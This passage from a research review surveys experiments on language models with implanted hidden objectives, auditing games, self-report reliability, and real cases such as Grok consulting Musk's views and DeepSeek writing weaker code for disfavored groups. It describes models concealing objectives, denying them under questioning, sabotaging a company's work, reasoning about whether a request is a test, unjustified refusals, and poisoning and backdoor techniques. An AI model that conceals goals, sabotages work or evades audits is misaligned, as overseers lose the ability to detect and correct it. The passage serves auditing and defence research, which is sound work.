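The held-out result fits the last two explanations, and the Haiku model's 11 points weakly favor a goal. Some of the Llama model's behavior is evidence against a goal. The biases in the documents include a severe penalty for admitting that flaws in the training process influence a model's behavior. Before the concealment training, the Llama model openly described its own biases to a user who had asked about its style, and even mentioned this penalty. A model trying to maximize the score would have kept quiet about its biases. The Llama model became secretive only after the researchers trained it to be, so its secrecy is not evidence that it was protecting a goal.

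Some evidence suggests that the separate biases have a common cause. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature was active when the model inserted needless decimals, recommended movies or encouraged people to vote, and also when it read the documents about reward models. This suggests that the behaviors share a representation and are less likely to be separate habits. But in the original Llama model the same feature responds to chemistry and other technical text, and a broad disposition, not only a goal, could have a single representation.

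Ordinary training may give a model little reason to prefer a goal over a list. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, approximated the scores of widely used reward models with a short weighted list of plain-language objectives, roughly

r(x, y) ≈ w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + w_k r_k(x, y)

and captured more than 90 percent of the reward models' behavior. If a short list predicts the score that well, a model that learned only the list would earn almost as much reward as one that aimed at the score itself.

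EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a related test using coding problems and 26 kinds of flawed automatic checker. After training on some of the exploits, models from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family used held-out exploits more often, whether or not they were prompted to hack. Qwen models did so only when prompted to hack, so they may have become better at exploiting checkers without becoming more inclined to do it unprompted.

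### The blind auditing game

In an auditing game, one group of researchers implants a problem in a model, and teams who don't know what it is try to find it. Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective, and three of the four human teams that investigated it found the objective.

Marks and colleagues also tried to get the model to reveal the objective by taking it out of the role in which it had learned to conceal it. When they had it write the user's next message instead of the assistant's, 1.2 percent of the samples revealed information about the reward-model biases. When they had it continue a text that described the assistant in the third person, 11.4 percent did. An auditor who drew 100 samples with the weaker method would have seen at least one revealing sample with probability

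1 − (1 − 0.012)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

but would still have had to recognize it among the others. Both methods stopped working on the Llama replication after its concealment training.

In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played the same game with tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and inspecting its internal activity. A single agent found the objective in 13 percent of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. The training-data search and the interpretability tools were key to success. In one case, an agent used the model's internal activity to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this in conversation. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so the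 success rates may be too high.

To solve the game, the auditor must find an odd habit and also explain why the model has it. Searching the training data helps because the documents contain the supposed reason. This shows what the developers tried to teach, but a model trained toward an objective can learn only some of the behavior that the objective would produce.

### Fifty-six models with implanted behaviors

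Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released a more varied collection of models, *AuditBench*. They trained Llama-3.3-70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They implanted each behavior with two alternative datasets. One contained 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behavior and 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other contained 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the assistant had shown the behavior. They combined each dataset with each of two kinds of training against confessing, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

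All 56 models showed their trained behavior more strongly than the untrained Llama across 50 test scenarios. The models trained on documents acted on the behavior after seeing only descriptions of it, as the command-line agents did after Hu and colleagues' stated-rule poison. But each scenario was designed to bring out the behavior the researchers had described, and a judge scored how strongly it appeared. One behavior is a secret wish for the user to become emotionally attached. A model could score highly without having that wish, by steering every conversation toward feelings even where that would drive the user away. The prompt also told each model which fictional assistant it was, so the models may partly have learned a character that they adopt when given that name.

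An investigating agent had ten guesses at each model's behavior. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0 percent with its best tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of plain text. Averaged over all the tools, it found 51.3 percent of the behaviors in the easiest group, models trained on documents with the weaker anti-confession training, and 22.2 percent in the hardest, models trained on demonstrations with the stronger version. The models trained on documents also confessed more readily. An attacker who trains a model on descriptions of a behavior instead of demonstrations may therefore make it easier to audit.

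### Sabotage aimed at one company

The kind of training that makes a model loyal to one party can also turn it against one. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work. They instructed a model to sabotage and let it reason in a scratchpad, then deleted the instruction and the reasoning and fine-tuned on the remaining text. For tasks unrelated to Anthropic, the training answers came from a model without the instruction.

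Two of the three saboteurs had trained on Anthropic's coding tasks but not on its internal question-and-answer tasks, which therefore served as a held-out test. With s as the rate of flawed answers that a judge considered possible sabotage, the effect of interest is

(s on Anthropic questions − s on other questions) in the saboteur, minus the same difference in the original model.

This effect was positive for both models, so the sabotage had spread to a kind of task absent from their sabotage examples. One model was also trained on documents that described its sabotage and gave a motive for it. The other had only coding examples, so it is the better evidence that demonstrations alone can spread hostility toward a chosen target to new kinds of task.

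The saboteurs also sabotaged some outside users' coding tasks, which did not involve harming Anthropic but resembled their training data in format. The sabotage spread less to a set of coding tasks with a different format. The saboteurs seem to have learned to respond to both the target and the format, much as the loyalty model trained without negative examples responded to both the politician and the extreme user.

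One transcript from the saboteur trained on documents looks more strategic than anything else in these experiments. Someone claimed to have authorization and demanded that it release an AI model outside the company. In its reasoning, it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic, considered whether the request was a test, and noted that refusing could win trust for later sabotage. It checked the authorization, found that it did not exist, and refused.

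A goal could explain this reasoning, but the model may also have been continuing the story in its documents, and a harmless model would also have refused. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to run many versions of the request, some with clear signs of a test and some without, and see whether the model's actions changed.

In a blind audit of the three saboteurs and two harmless models, a human auditor working with an automated agent identified all five correctly within two hours. Working alone, the agent flagged only one saboteur. It had found clear sabotage by the other two, but this evidence was lost when the agent averaged over about 2,100 transcripts, many of which showed unrelated erratic behavior. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to avoid detection, so this was an easy case.

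### What a model's own statements add

Asking the model takes much less work than any of these audits. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) describes Betley and colleagues' finding that models can state behaviors they learned in fine-tuning, even though no training example described those behaviors. It also reports that a rank-1 adapter is enough to produce this ability, and that a single steering vector can reproduce the full effect. The ability is specific to the trained domain, which suggests that fine-tuning links a particular behavior to its description rather than giving the model a general ability to inspect itself.

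*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) measures whether a backdoored model can state its trigger when the prompt doesn't contain it. A correct answer would help a defender find the backdoor, but it wouldn't show whether the model pursues a goal once the trigger appears.

Training a model to report hidden behaviors gives uneven results. Researchers train an add-on called an introspection adapter on many models with known implants, then attach it to a new model to make that model describe its own implants. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), one adapter's report rate ranged from 100 percent to zero across eight fine-tuned models, one of which was a control with no hidden behavior.

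The evidence on ordinary models is more discouraging. In *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026), Blandfort and Pawar ran twelve model configurations through nine tests, one of which measured how often a model gave up a correct answer under pressure. They then asked the models to predict their own rates. The table shows the average correlation between prediction and behavior, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

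| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

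Models' descriptions of themselves predicted their behavior no better than their descriptions of AI agents in general. When asked about themselves rather than a generic agent, models mainly gave more flattering answers, rating harmful behavior 0.15 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Models from leading laboratories did not do significantly better than smaller ones.

These were ordinary models without implanted goals, so the result does not contradict Betley and colleagues. Fine-tuning that strongly changes one behavior may leave something the model can report, while a rate that varies across hundreds of situations may not be stored in a form the model can state. The control is also useful for models with implanted goals. If the office assistant says it wants company X to succeed, an auditor should also ask it what a typical office assistant wants, and put the same question to an unpoisoned copy.

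### Why neither an admission nor a denial settles the question

A model can admit to misalignment that it does not have. When *AuditBench* added a steering vector for honesty to the models' activations, the models often made such false admissions, and the investigating agent's success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 percent as it followed them up.

An admission can also repeat the training data without describing the model's actual motives. When the Llama model explained its style to the user, it cited Oxford research described in its training documents. It was at least repeating what it had read, and its explanation would have sounded the same whether it sought high scores or had only learned the habits. One control would be to train a model on documents that attribute the same objective to a different, named assistant. If that model still claimed the objective as its own, the claim would show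 little more than familiarity with the documents.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) provide the clearest evidence that denials are unreliable. In *Spilling the Beans*, they gave GPT-4.1 a hidden objective in its system prompt, such as booking only one expensive airline, and told it to keep the objective secret. Under questioning, it always denied having one. They then fine-tuned it on 770 short examples in which the assistant answers a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then honestly says whether the answer was true. After that it admitted its hidden objectives almost every time, even though the examples never mentioned objectives. They summarize detection with the F1 score,

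F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of admissions that are true and recall the share of hidden objectives that the model admits. It rose from 0 to 0.98. The model still carried out the hidden objectives as often as before, so its honesty had changed but its behavior had not.

The experiment shows that a model can deny an objective written in plain text in its instructions. It does not show that the same training would make a model reveal an objective stored in its weights. The admissions also reflected the instructions whether or not the model had managed to carry them out, so they showed what someone had told it to do.

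A model may also fail to report a behavior because it never learned to describe it. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to avoid five ingredients in recipes. Compliance rose from 4 to about 90 percent, but the model's score for stating the constraint fell from 0.48 out of 5 to 0.16 after supervised fine-tuning and to 0.07 after training with a reward. Adding examples of the model describing its own constraint did not restore the ability. A model with a trained preference could likewise deny it without concealing anything.

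How much a denial should change an auditor's mind depends on how often models with and without the goal would deny it:

odds of a goal after a denial = odds before · P(denial | goal) / P(denial | no goal)

After concealment training, the Llama model's confession rate was near zero. If such a model denies its objective 99 times out of 100, and a model without the objective always denies having it, one denial multiplies the odds that the model has the objective by 0.99, so it is almost worthless as evidence. An admission is stronger evidence, but only if the auditor knows how often clean models admit the same thing under the same questioning.

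A model's statement about its objective is more useful when it leads to a prediction that an auditor can test. For example, a model that claims to seek high scores from reward models could say what it would do if they began to penalize chocolate. In a separate conversation, the auditor could then tell the model that they had done so and ask for a dessert recipe.

### What an outsider could supply

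The researchers chose the whole training sequence in these experiments, and each stage reinforced the objective or hid it, so none of the experiments was a poisoning attack. In the reward-model experiment, they scored answers by counting the biases in them, then trained on the best and worst. An outsider cannot choose a developer's preference pairs or run a concealment stage. The results show that deliberate training can implant something close to an objective, but not that a few inserted examples can.

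The documents are the part of the training that an outsider could most easily imitate. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model directly on them, and this was enough to make it describe the objective as its own under interrogation, before any preference training. But such documents would be a tiny share of a real pretraining corpus.

The later stages of training would also differ, because a developer unaware of the documents would train the model to give good answers, which would often mean a recipe without chocolate. To test whether the objective survives, an experimenter could include the documents in a pretraining run at a realistic dose, apply ordinary post-training, and repeat the held-out and news-article tests.

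## Context-dependent behavior seen in released models

Researchers who implant a behavior know what they put into the training data, but outsiders who see a behavior in a released model have to work out where it came from. Two cases in 2025 resembled what an implanted goal might produce, though nobody has shown that poisoning caused either. A chatbot consulted its owner's opinions before answering, and a coding model wrote weaker code for groups that the Chinese government opposes.

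### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025. Two days later, in *Grok* (2025), the programmer Willison described asking it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. The visible reasoning showed a web search for Musk's stance and a search of his posts on the social network X. Grok then answered "Israel". According to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025), the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked Grok about the conflict and found that 54 of its 64 citations concerned Musk's views. The article adds that the news site TechCrunch saw the same behavior on other contested topics.

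The system prompt did not mention Musk. It told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. That leaves several explanations:

- **Deliberate training.** xAI may have trained the model to defer to Musk. The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) describes his efforts to mold Grok into a challenger of what he considers "woke" orthodoxy, so a motive existed.
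- **Self-knowledge.** The system prompt says that xAI built Grok, and the model knows that Musk owns xAI. When a user asks for its opinion, it looks up the person most likely to speak for it. Willison thought this the best guess.
- **A side effect of training it to search.** A model that has learned to search whenever it lacks an answer will also search when the question has none. xAI reported a similar fault with the question of Grok's surname. Grok has no surname, so it searched the web and found a meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler".
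- **Chance.** Answers vary between runs, and people are more likely to post the surprising ones.

On July 15, xAI gave an explanation that combines the second and third. It said that the model reasons that an AI has no opinion, then searches for what xAI or Musk has said to align itself with the company. This matches the visible reasoning, but only xAI can check it against the training data, and the company has an interest in an innocent explanation.

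Two of Willison's observations suggest that Grok didn't have a goal of spreading Musk's views. When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok searched more widely and wrote a long comparison of both sides. In another user's run, it looked for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's and answered "Palestine". A model with that goal would have had reason to use Musk's views in both cases. But these are single runs, and nobody published how often Grok searched for Musk's views. Howard's 54 citations can't show this because they all come from one answer.

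A better test would keep the question fixed and change what the system prompt says about the model's maker. The table shows what three explanations predict, and its last column is a test for a goal.

| Explanation | Prompt names another company and owner | Advice on a contract for which one of Musk's companies is bidding |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | Looks up the other owner | Ordinary advice |
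| Trained deference to Musk's opinions | Still looks up Musk | Ordinary advice, unless he has commented on the contract |
| Goal of advancing Musk's interests | Still looks up Musk, or hides that it does | Favors his company, and more so when the bid needs help |

xAI's remedy was a new line in the system prompt, telling Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. xAI also said that a fix to the underlying model was in the works, as The Decoder (2025) reported. The prompt change left the weights as they were, so it could suppress the habit without removing its cause. It also meant that outsiders could no longer repeat the original observations under the same conditions.

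### Weaker code for Tibet and Falun Gong

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) concerns DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. CrowdStrike is an American company that sells security software, so it benefits commercially from alarming findings about AI-written code. The company ran the published weights directly, which means a filter in DeepSeek's app could not have caused the flaws.

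The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in 10 security categories and varied only the system prompt, which could say, for example, that the code was for a financial institution based in Tibet. With 121 versions of the system prompt and five attempts at each task, every model they tested received

121 × 50 × 5 = 30,250 prompts.

Another language model scored each answer for vulnerabilities. It agreed with a human annotator on 91 percent of a sample of 85.

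When the prompt included no added description, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 percent of cases. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, it did so in 27.2 percent. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, though the relative increase is 43 percent. CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The model refused 45 percent of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, its reasoning noted that the group was sensitive, decided to concentrate on the technical question and planned the code in detail, but the model then refused.

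The Tibet figure is less certain than it looks. Each version of the system prompt produced 250 answers, so if the baseline also rests on 250, the formula from the earlier worked example gives a difference of 8.2 points plus or minus about 7. With 120 versions to compare against the baseline, about six would differ significantly by chance alone. But those chance differences would not cluster around subjects that are sensitive in China, so the pattern is better evidence than any single rate. The baseline also mentions neither Tibet nor an industrial control system, so the comparison can't separate their effects. A prompt about the same system in another region would be a better baseline.

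The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet and Taiwan queries* gives a baseline of about 23 percent for an earlier round of results, which the *Washington Post* reported in September 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports a rate of 42.1 percent for Islamic State projects and says the model refused 61 percent of such requests. Almost every government condemns the Islamic State, so at least part of the effect may be a general tendency to help disreputable customers less.

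CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to adhere to "core socialist values", and the company suggests that training for this purpose taught the model to associate certain names with something bad, which then affected its code. It compares this to emergent misalignment. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* lists possible explanations including deliberate sabotage and training data that contained worse code from some regions.

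| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of disfavored groups | Programs in which only some flaws can be exploited | Flaws appear where an attacker could use them |
| Side effect of political training | The same model before that training | The effect is absent |
| Worse code from some regions | Regions with few programmers and no political sensitivity | The code is equally weak |
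| Reluctance to help suspect customers | Groups with a bad reputation that Chinese politics ignores | The code is equally weak |
| Any irrelevant detail lowers quality | Neutral details of the same length | The code is equally weak |

The published examples don't look much like sabotage. One program for a Tibetan bank was not valid code, so it would not have run, and its flaws would have been no use to an attacker. A web application for a Uyghur group left its administration page open to everyone, which a competent tester would notice at once. The sleeper agents that wrote vulnerable code when they appeared to be working with other agents show that a model can be deliberately trained to produce conditional flaws of this kind, but they don't show that DeepSeek did this.

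Outsiders can approximate the second control because DeepSeek also published V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. *R1dacted* (2025) gave both models the same 10,030 politically sensitive prompts and found similar censorship in V3, but at a much lower rate. Much of R1's censorship therefore seems to have come from its later training. Running CrowdStrike's coding tasks on V3 would show whether R1's weaker code also came from that training.

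CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on R1's answers, and found that its biases were often more extreme than R1's. If the original Llama lacks these biases, they passed from R1 to the smaller model through training data, without any attacker. Comparing the two Llamas on the same prompts would show whether it does.

### Behavior traced to the format of training data

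*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that irrelevant features of a prompt often change what models do. Developers assemble post-training data from many separate datasets, each meant to teach one behavior. If the requests in a dataset share an incidental feature, such as formal wording, the model can learn to respond to that feature with the behavior. This gives reason to doubt CrowdStrike's reasoning that details irrelevant to a coding task should not affect the code unless the model is biased.

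They searched for such effects automatically. A language model writes prompts with sampled features, such as "uses imperative language", and a judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it misapplies a behavior. The search stores the worst cases and gives each feature a the weight

w(a) = Σ sⱼ, summed over the stored prompts j that have feature a,

so features that occur in many bad cases turn up more often in the next round. Unjustified refusals made up all of the final results for Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 mini, 13 percent for Gemini 3 and 1 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures show how easily a search finds failures, not how often users meet them.

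Some of the triggers are very odd. Haiku 4.5 told users that 5+8=13 was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. In 20 attempts per wording, it always denied that 2+5=7 when the question began "Is it correct that", and never when it began "Is it true that". Nobody could plausibly have wanted this, but if a model reacted as sharply to a company's name, the reaction might look planted.

Murray and colleagues traced these behaviors in Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which published all of the model's post-training data. They could not do this for the commercial models, whose training data are private. Given a faulty answer, their tool finds the 1,000 training responses that most resemble it in the faulty respect, then counts which features the requests paired with those responses share. Tülu 3 tended to answer formally worded questions with code. The word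 "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85 percent of those uses came from a single coding dataset.

The researchers also tested the cause of another fault, Tülu 3's denial that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. About 250 training examples had taught it to reject false claims in the same form, such as a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. Models trained with fewer of these examples, or with added examples that accepted true claims, made fewer false denials. The Grok and DeepSeek cases lack this control, which changes the data and keeps the rest of the training the same. The tracing covered only supervised fine-tuning, but in the cases the researchers followed further, later preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some learned habits and weakened others without removing them.

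Tülu 3 learned that Ai2 had made it from just 220 of its 940,000 training examples, about 0.02 percent, and it sometimes claimed that Ai2 had made other companies' models too. An attacker might manage to insert that many examples. The result also suggests that a model's idea of its maker can affect its answers in ways the developer did not plan, which makes xAI's explanation of Grok more believable.

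When Murray and colleagues gave Tülu 3 logic questions laid out like its data-extraction training exercises, its answers became 70 percent shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14 percent. Qwen2-7B, which had not been trained on those exercises, hardly changed. An irrelevant feature of the prompt had made Tülu 3 do worse work without any hostility toward the user. DeepSeek's training data may similarly pair names like Falun Gong with short, guarded answers, and some of that manner may carry over into the model's code. This is a guess, since DeepSeek has not published the data.

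Dubiński and colleagues cite these findings to support their concern about conditional misalignment, since ordinary training data are uneven enough for incidental cues to become triggers.

### No confirmed case of an implanted goal

As of late 2026, there seems to be no public, confirmed case of a released model with a goal implanted through data poisoning. The closest reports are demonstrations in which poisoning produced a set response or a chosen kind of flaw. In July 2026, the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear made an open model write code that attackers could exploit to run their own commands. It took ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and model files can lead coding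 agents to run an attacker's code.

Another Microsoft technique, Lazarus, uses no training data. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons made an agent run a preset command when a trigger appeared. Microsoft has not seen attackers use it.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none exist, because the available tools are poorly suited to finding one. Microsoft built a scanner that extracts memorized text from a model and checks fragments of it for signs of a trigger. The scanner needs the model's files and works best on backdoors with a fixed output, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). It could therefore miss a model that chooses its own way to pursue a goal. For Lazarus,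 Help Net Security says reliable detection requires comparing the weights with the unmodified originals. If the poison was in the developer's own training data, no clean original exists.

Ordinary testing often misses rare behavior. If an implanted goal affects one conversation in 10,000, an outsider who tries 1,000 varied prompts has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing it.

### What outsiders cannot settle without the training data

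A model's answer depends on its weights, the prompt and random sampling. If deliberate training, poisoning and a formatting accident had all led to the same weights, prompting the model could not reveal which was responsible. Behavioral tests can therefore help determine whether Grok acts for Musk's benefit or only looks up his opinions, but not whether someone intended that behavior. Access to the weights allows more tests, and it let CrowdStrike rule out filters in the app as an explanation, but it doesn't settle the question of intent.

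A developer who has the training data can look for the examples responsible for a behavior and retrain without them, as Murray and colleagues did for Tülu 3. Finding those examples doesn't show whether anyone intended the behavior. The 250 examples about inventions came from a dataset meant to make the model less willing to accept false premises, but an attacker who wanted it to deny true claims could have written the same ones. To tell an attack from a mistake, an investigator would also need records of who supplied the examples and why the developer accepted them.
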